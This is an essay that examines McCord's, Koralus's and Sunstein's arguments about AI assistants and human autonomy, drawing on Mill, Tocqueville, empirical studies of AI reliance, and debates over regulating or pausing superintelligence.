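Koralus's alternative is an AI that leaves the judgment to its user. He models it on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students have faced the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to win them over to a particular answer. Students may disagree with the tutor and still have learned something. Koralus's test is whether the user's judgment has reached what he calls erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for questioning), meaning that the user would keep it after considering an appropriate range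 of further questions.

He illustrates this with a food-delivery app. A man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would have ordered the same after long reflection. If the app first shows him a large sign about today's most popular dish, he may order that for fear of missing out, a motive he would reject if he thought about it. The sign would then have led him away from a choice he would have stood by, even though it removed no options.

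This test is easier to pass than McCord's. Koralus says a judgment can be in equilibrium even if the person has never considered the questions, and he thinks people need surroundings in which their quick choices are usually sound, such as a carefully stocked fridge. The woman who takes the recommended car might keep her autonomy in his sense if she would still want the car after questioning. By McCord's standard she has still lost something, because she did none of the deliberation herself. Koralus's standard is more practical, since nobody can deliberate about everything, but it doesn't account for Mill's point about practice.

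Questions can steer people too. Koralus concedes that a sophist can ask them, and that a tutor's own opinions influence which ones come up. He proposes letting users own and configure their assistants, keep their deliberations private, and draw questions from communities they have chosen to join. This would spread the power to select questions among many groups, but it wouldn't help someone who joins only groups that share their blind spots.

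### Exams, code and logic puzzles

McCord cites three studies as early evidence that people are losing independent judgment. In one of them, *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. McCord reports both figures correctly but leaves out a third group, whose AI tutor gave hints devised with teachers and withheld the answers. That group did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam as students without AI. This result supports Koralus's proposal more than McCord's general warning.

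The second study, by Joel Becker and colleagues (2025) at the research group METR, is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from projects they knew well and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they estimated that it had made them 20% faster. McCord treats the 24% forecast as what they believed about their actual speed, so he puts the gap between belief and result at 43 percentage points instead of 39. The developers' error is still striking, but it was about speed, and nobody tested whether they had become worse at programming.

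The slowdown may not have lasted. In February 2026 METR reported that returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. METR considered the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so the tasks where AI helped most were probably missing from the study. That reluctance is arguably better evidence of reliance than the figure McCord used, though people also dislike giving up tools that work well.

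In the third study, *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2025) had people use ChatGPT to solve logic problems from law-school admission tests. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. McCord concludes that the people most immersed in AI were the most mistaken about its effect on their "independent capacity". But the participants were judging their scores with AI, and the researchers didn't test what they could do without it.

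Of the three studies, only the Turkish one tested what people could do without AI. Its results make it credible that students learn less when a machine does the exercise for them, and that the machine's design can change the result. This is relevant to McCord's fear that a generation raised with Choice Engines will never acquire the skill. The study provides little evidence about the woman with the car, who starts with mature judgment and supposedly loses it. It also used mathematics exams, which have right answers, whereas autonomy is partly about deciding what to want. To test McCord's claim, researchers would have to follow people who had delegated real decisions for years, take the advice away, and see how well they could choose and whether they could still question their own priorities.

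### Doctors and a locked liquor cabinet

People have always relied on others who know more. A reader of an earlier essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog, who had some experience of medicine, technology and academia, wrote that anyone in a specialised society must trust experts on most things and can learn autonomy in only "a small number of niches, at best". The reader asked whether that was enough. Relying on a Choice Engine to compare cars shouldn't destroy a person's freedom if relying on a doctor doesn't.

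McCord could answer that a doctor advises only on health, and that the patient can ask another doctor. A single assistant that handles medicine, money, work and romance has far more influence over a person's priorities than any specialist, and the person has fewer independent opinions to compare with its advice. This defence works for the all-purpose adviser of "autocomplete for life", but it is much weaker for the separate tools for pensions and refrigerators that Sunstein mostly describes.

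Another reader, commenting on McCord's reply to Sunstein, suggested that people could decide where they want more autonomy and delegate the rest. Someone who spends no time comparing insurance policies has more time to decide whether to change careers. This seems right, provided people use the time that way and keep the important choices for themselves. McCord expects people with strong habits of deliberation to do this and others to hand over their judgment entirely, which would widen an existing inequality.

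*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a parallel argument about the choices most worth keeping for ourselves, those that transform a person's life, can't be undone and rule out other lives that person could have led. People may seem to be making such choices while losing the ability to make them well. Its test for AI is whether it protects and builds this ability. That is a narrower and more workable aim than asking people to deliberate over every purchase.

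A third reader asked about a family that locks the liquor cabinet to protect an alcoholic relative. The question is harder for McCord if the drinker asks for the lock. McCord's essay opens with a system that detects that its user eats sensibly all day but "falls apart" at ten in the evening, and rearranges the menu accordingly. If she set the rule herself in the morning, the system is enforcing her own priority against a passing impulse, and she may govern herself better with it than without it. McCord's argument needs to distinguish a system that holds people to their own standards from one that sets the standards for them.

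Sunstein doesn't appear to have answered McCord. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's summary of his lecture on liberal AI covers human errors that cause discrimination and the role of chance in justice. But he pays more attention to autonomy than McCord suggests. In 2020 he accepted that respect for people as choosers might be a decisive objection to paternalism, even when they choose badly. In December 2025, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, he discussed when people should insist on deciding for themselves. However, he leaves out Mill's idea that people need practice at choosing. Respecting their right to refuse doesn't give them that practice.

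Sunstein could make room for individuality, because Mill treats it as part of welfare. Mill calls it "one of the principal ingredients of human happiness", and he appeals throughout to utility, understood broadly enough to include a person's growth. An ingredient can be weighed against others, so a follower of Mill might accept a little less practice at choosing in return for a longer life or a secure old age. But Sunstein would then have to subtract the lost practice each time a Choice Engine improves a decision, and he would miss it if he measured only whether people end up with better cars and pensions.

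## What does he take from Tocqueville, and what governance follows?

McCord's fear of help that works too well goes back to Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, published in two volumes in 1835 and 1840. Tocqueville was a French magistrate from a noble family who had travelled in the United States. He thought equality was replacing the old social ranks and that nobody could bring them back, so he asked how equal people could also stay free.

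In the first volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville warned of the tyranny of the majority. He writes that a person wronged by the American majority has nowhere to turn, because the majority chooses the legislature and the executive, fills the juries and in some states elects the judges. The majority's power over opinion struck him even more. A writer who offends the majority keeps his life, property and civil rights, but his political career is over, his opponents denounce him, people who agree with him say nothing, and he eventually gives up. Tocqueville thought this pressure worked better than the Inquisition, which never managed to keep irreligious books out of Spain, whereas Americans no longer wished to publish them.

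By 1840 Tocqueville feared a milder kind of oppression. He imagined a crowd of equal people, each caring only for family, friends and small pleasures, and above them an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for their security, manages their affairs and covers society with small, complicated rules. Unlike a parent, it keeps people in childhood instead of preparing them for adulthood. It seldom forces anyone to act, but people gradually lose the use of their will. Tocqueville couldn't find a name for this power, which later readers called soft despotism. He didn't think elections would cure it, because people who no longer run their own small affairs would choose their rulers badly and console themselves that they had picked their own guardians.

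### Elena and her assistant

McCord applies both warnings to AI in the Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* (2026). He argues that the two powers stayed separate in Tocqueville's time, when public opinion influenced what people thought and the state governed what they did. An AI assistant could combine them, since people use it both to get things done and to decide what to think. It also works in private, with one person at a time.

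McCord's example is Elena, a journalist in her mid-thirties whose job is to weigh competing claims and find her own angle. At first she uses an AI assistant as she would an intern, to summarise long documents and sharpen her interview questions, but soon she uses it by default. It adapts to her beat and style, and she files stories faster than ever, which delights her editor. She feels more certain than before that she is thinking for herself, even though she now sees a narrower range of information. Her rivals get the same consensus view from the same assistant, and nobody writes the story that would have challenged it.

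McCord exaggerates how new this is. Tocqueville wrote that the majority's power was "physical and moral at the same time", and that it acted on people's will as well as their conduct. The clearer difference is that Tocqueville's writer suffers for an opinion he has formed, while Elena gets the consensus before she has formed one.

The story also requires her rivals to get the same answers. That is plausible even if they use different products, since Hewitt and colleagues found that six leading models moved people's opinions in much the same way. But newspapers compete for exclusive stories, so once every assistant suggests the same angle, an editor has a reason to pay for a different one. The danger is greater for people who use AI to form opinions about a tax or a war, because nobody rewards them for originality.

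McCord considers the objection that teachers, parents and traditions also shape people's minds. He answers that a good teacher sets questions to prepare students to set their own, whereas a tutelary power is content for people to need it forever. This distinction follows Tocqueville's comparison with a parent, and it is a good test for a tutoring program but too broad for most other services. A plumber is also content for people to need him forever, and that doesn't make them less free. The test works only for abilities that people ought to have themselves, so McCord has to say which those are. For Elena, finding an angle is surely one of them, but summarising a long report may not be.

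McCord thinks people who let a machine make every first move would lose greatness as well as everyday judgment. He describes greatness as autonomy exercised to its fullest, when someone attempts something for which there is no script. Tocqueville had half feared that equality would extinguish greatness, but he found it among American merchants, who sailed to China and back on brackish water and salt meat to sell tea for a penny a pound less than the English.

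### Pauses and habits

McCord takes from Tocqueville the idea of "forms", the procedures that stand between wanting something and getting it. A jury has to deliberate before the state punishes anyone, and a legislature has to debate before it passes a law. McCord thinks people need these delays because that is when they exercise their will, by asking whether what they want is worth wanting. He fears a machine that satisfies every wish immediately will remove the delay.

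Tocqueville noticed that democratic people hate delay, but he valued forms chiefly as a barrier between the ruler and the people, which slows the ruler and gives the people time to look around. A chatbot that asks its user to think again slows the user, who is the weaker party. A form in Tocqueville's sense would slow the company, for instance by requiring it to give notice before changing how an assistant ranks sources. Of McCord's proposals, the public log of AI answers that he and his co-authors suggested in Reason comes closest to such a form.

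McCord is doubtful about law. He writes that Tocqueville looked beneath it to mores, the habits of heart and mind that determine whether a law has any effect. On this view, a statute can't restore the habit of self-government once people have lost it, and isn't needed while they still have it. People acquire the habit by practice in townships, juries and associations. Tocqueville did think that circumstances and manners restrained American government more than its laws did.

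Tocqueville still expected a good deal from law. He thought it "necessary and desirable" for a democracy to have an active and powerful government, and wanted only to prevent it from abusing its strength. His safeguards included elected local officials, a free press, and courts that would hear the humblest complaint. McCord says Tocqueville left no policy programme, but near the end of the book Tocqueville lists the main tasks of lawmakers, such as setting firm limits on government and securing private rights. The Cosmos Institute's 2024 manifesto quotes part of this list, in which Tocqueville calls preserving the individual's independence and originality "the first object… in the age we are entering". The ellipsis omits the words that assign this task to legislators.

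### A despotism without a centre

In his Lyceum remarks, McCord described soft despotism as a weakening of autonomy by "disempowering, centralizing forces". In *Greatness and the Machine* he writes that it "doesn't gather in one place", so there is no concentrated power for a constitution to separate. He therefore treats ownership of the models and computing power as a question for Montesquieu, and says Tocqueville's instinct was to spread power instead of dividing it.

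The earlier description is closer to Tocqueville, who wrote of a single central government. The later one fits AI better, but it weakens the case for McCord's pillar of decentralization. If a dozen companies sold assistants that all made people dependent, the market would be decentralized, but people would still lose the habit of judging. Customers could choose among these guardians, but Tocqueville thought such a choice was inadequate consolation.

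McCord can keep decentralization as a pillar if it means taking part in decisions, as people did in the township, and not just having several suppliers. In the 2026 Cosmos Institute Q&A, he says the meaningful unit of self-government is rarely the nation-state alone, and points to the firms, religious groups and local institutions between the individual and the state. He doesn't say what rules such groups might make about AI, but the reporters in Elena's newsroom, for example, could agree to write down their own angle before they consult an assistant. A school or a union could make a similar rule, and its members would practise self-government by arguing about it.

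Tocqueville feared the state, so only part of his argument applies to a commercial product. A company can't tax its customers or regulate their inheritances, and they can cancel their subscriptions. Tocqueville objected above all to "extorted obedience", and willing users aren't coerced. The part that applies is his account of how people lose their independence through help with small daily matters while the outward signs of freedom remain.

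In one respect a company is a worse guardian than an elected government, because users don't elect the people who run it. Tocqueville much preferred an elected guardian to an "irresponsible person or body of persons". Yet he also counted commercial associations among the defences against an overbearing state, so an AI company could be both a counterweight to government and a guardian of its own customers. If a government ran its services through the company's assistant, Tocqueville's original fear of a guardian state would apply in full.

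### Building before regulating

McCord told a reader in the Q&A that regulation isn't the best tool for most concerns about children, loneliness, work and communities. He calls the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a case of "doctor-induced illness". He says it created compliance costs that only the largest companies can afford while doing almost nothing about the risks. He offers no evidence for either claim. The claim about costs makes some sense, since a fixed cost burdens small firms more than large ones. But a law that applied only to the developers of the most capable models would avoid this problem.

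McCord would rather ask what people should build, fund and teach. On these questions he sees signs of an alliance between religious conservatives and secular social democrats, to which he would add old-school liberals. He hopes the work will stay outside electoral politics for as long as possible, because party conflict would reduce it to an argument about how much to regulate. This is an odd hope for an admirer of Tocqueville's township, because citizens who leave a question to builders and funders are not governing themselves on it.

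McCord's main remedy is for builders to put effort back where it makes the user stronger. He thinks they should do this soon, because the people who use AI best today learned to read, argue and judge before it existed, and their successors may not learn these skills. A reader of *Greatness and the Machine* asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would offer a setting that makes users do more of the work, when American companies grow by selling convenience. McCord's own theory suggests they won't, because if democratic people resent every delay, most will choose an assistant without one. Some customers do pay for effort, as gym members do, and schools may buy it for their pupils. Grants like the institute's can fund prototypes. But none of this gives the maker of a general assistant much reason to slow its users down.

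Someone also has to decide which tasks people benefit from doing themselves. McCord rejects the philosopher-king, who looks after people without developing their abilities, and says builders can protect people's choices but can't tell them what their lives are for. Yet a builder whose tool makes Elena find her own angle but summarises her documents for her has already decided which of her abilities matter. If she can turn that requirement off, she probably will on a busy day, but if she can't, the builder has become her guardian. It would be better for Elena and her colleagues to set the rule and for the builder to supply a tool that can enforce it.

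### How much should people take on trust?

In *Working at the Same Time to Animate and to Restrain*, the political scientist Robert Ballingall (2019) argues that admirers of Tocqueville's love of liberty overlook how much he thought democratic citizens need authority. Tocqueville wrote that even the greatest philosopher takes a million things on faith, and that someone who tried to check every belief would never get to the bottom of any. He called accepting some opinions on another person's word a "salutary servitude" because it frees the mind to examine other opinions properly. People who refuse all authority can't form every opinion themselves, so they take theirs from the majority and believe they are thinking independently.

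That describes Elena well and changes the diagnosis, because her trouble is partly that she follows an authority without knowing it. She might be safer with settled convictions and an experienced editor whose judgment she had chosen to trust. McCord allows for this at the end of his essay, where he praises reverence for standards that people did not set themselves, such as the one Admiral Rickover left to the crews of American nuclear submarines.

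Mill's Trident is an argument for re-examining even true beliefs, whereas Tocqueville thought that ideas about God and human nature were most worth shielding from constant individual questioning. He feared that most people who doubted these ideas would stop thinking about them and become ready for servitude. If he was right, an AI that challenged all its users' convictions could make some users more dependent. McCord relies on both thinkers without settling this disagreement. Ballingall also doubts that Tocqueville fully trusted his own remedies, since America's success owed much to its Puritan beginnings, which other countries can't copy.

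### A pause, a treaty or separate paths

McCord's distrust of central direction matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his manifesto, he objects to a "world-state" partly on the grounds that nobody can foresee a technology's long-term effects well enough to redesign society around them, so people must be able to learn as they go. He doesn't discuss a pause there, but his preference for gradual reform counts against a worldwide halt.

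Many people want to ban or delay superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories of a call for a ban, who include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. McCord wanted an alliance across party lines, but this one formed around a prohibition. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Even two of McCord's supporters, both early contributors to the Cosmos Institute, write on the blog Continuations that any positive future depends on avoiding existential risk from superintelligence.

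*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt to dangerous advances that would preserve access to current, safe applications. Since an agreement between governments is not a world-state, McCord would have to show that enforcing it would lead to one in order to reject it on his own grounds.

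When a reader asked about the United States and China, McCord said he didn't want a global regime to impose one model of AI governance. He wants political communities to develop AI in line with their own ways of life "without crushing each other". He takes a warning from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, the German philosopher who extended Kant's idea of autonomy from individuals to nations and ended up defending a closed state with a special German mission. McCord concludes that national autonomy is safe only when combined with truth-seeking and decentralization. He admits that his principles conflict when a country's way of life includes suppressing its own citizens' autonomy, and he doesn't say which should prevail.

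He does not assume that superintelligent AI will be safe. He would trust highly capable systems only as far as they remain "corrigible, contestable, and embedded in institutions that preserve human judgment". People must be able to correct a system, and to question and refuse its guidance when it matters most. A company's assurance can't show that a model meets this demanding condition, so someone independent has to test the model and have the power to act on a bad result.

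### When the danger is to other people

Dangerous hacking ability is a hard case for this approach. Suppose a company built a model that could break into well-protected computer networks without human help, at a price an ordinary criminal could afford.

McCord doesn't appear to have discussed such a case, so applying his principles to it is an extrapolation. Most of his remedies rely on users learning to notice and resist an assistant's influence. But a hospital whose records a criminal has locked may never have used the model or received guidance it could refuse. Good habits of judgment won't protect the hospital, and a local association can't stop an attacker abroad. Having many AI suppliers may increase the risk, because the attacker needs only one with weak safeguards.

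A voluntary delay fits McCord's views best. The company could hold the model back until it had better safeguards against misuse, without a government forcing it to. But one company can't slow its rivals, which might release something just as dangerous in the meantime. Like people under a kind guardian, the public would also have to hope that the company's managers judged well.

A delay before release is a form in Tocqueville's sense, since it slows the strong and gives everyone else time to repair their networks. Ordinary law could require the delay, along with independent tests of what a model can break into. Such a law would need no world authority and wouldn't tell anyone how to think or live. McCord could consistently accept it, because he rejects regulation as the default and for most social concerns, but not for every danger. Attacks also cross borders, so governments would need agreements,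 including between Washington and Beijing. McCord has reason to support these agreements, since he makes it a condition that nations develop AI without crushing each other.
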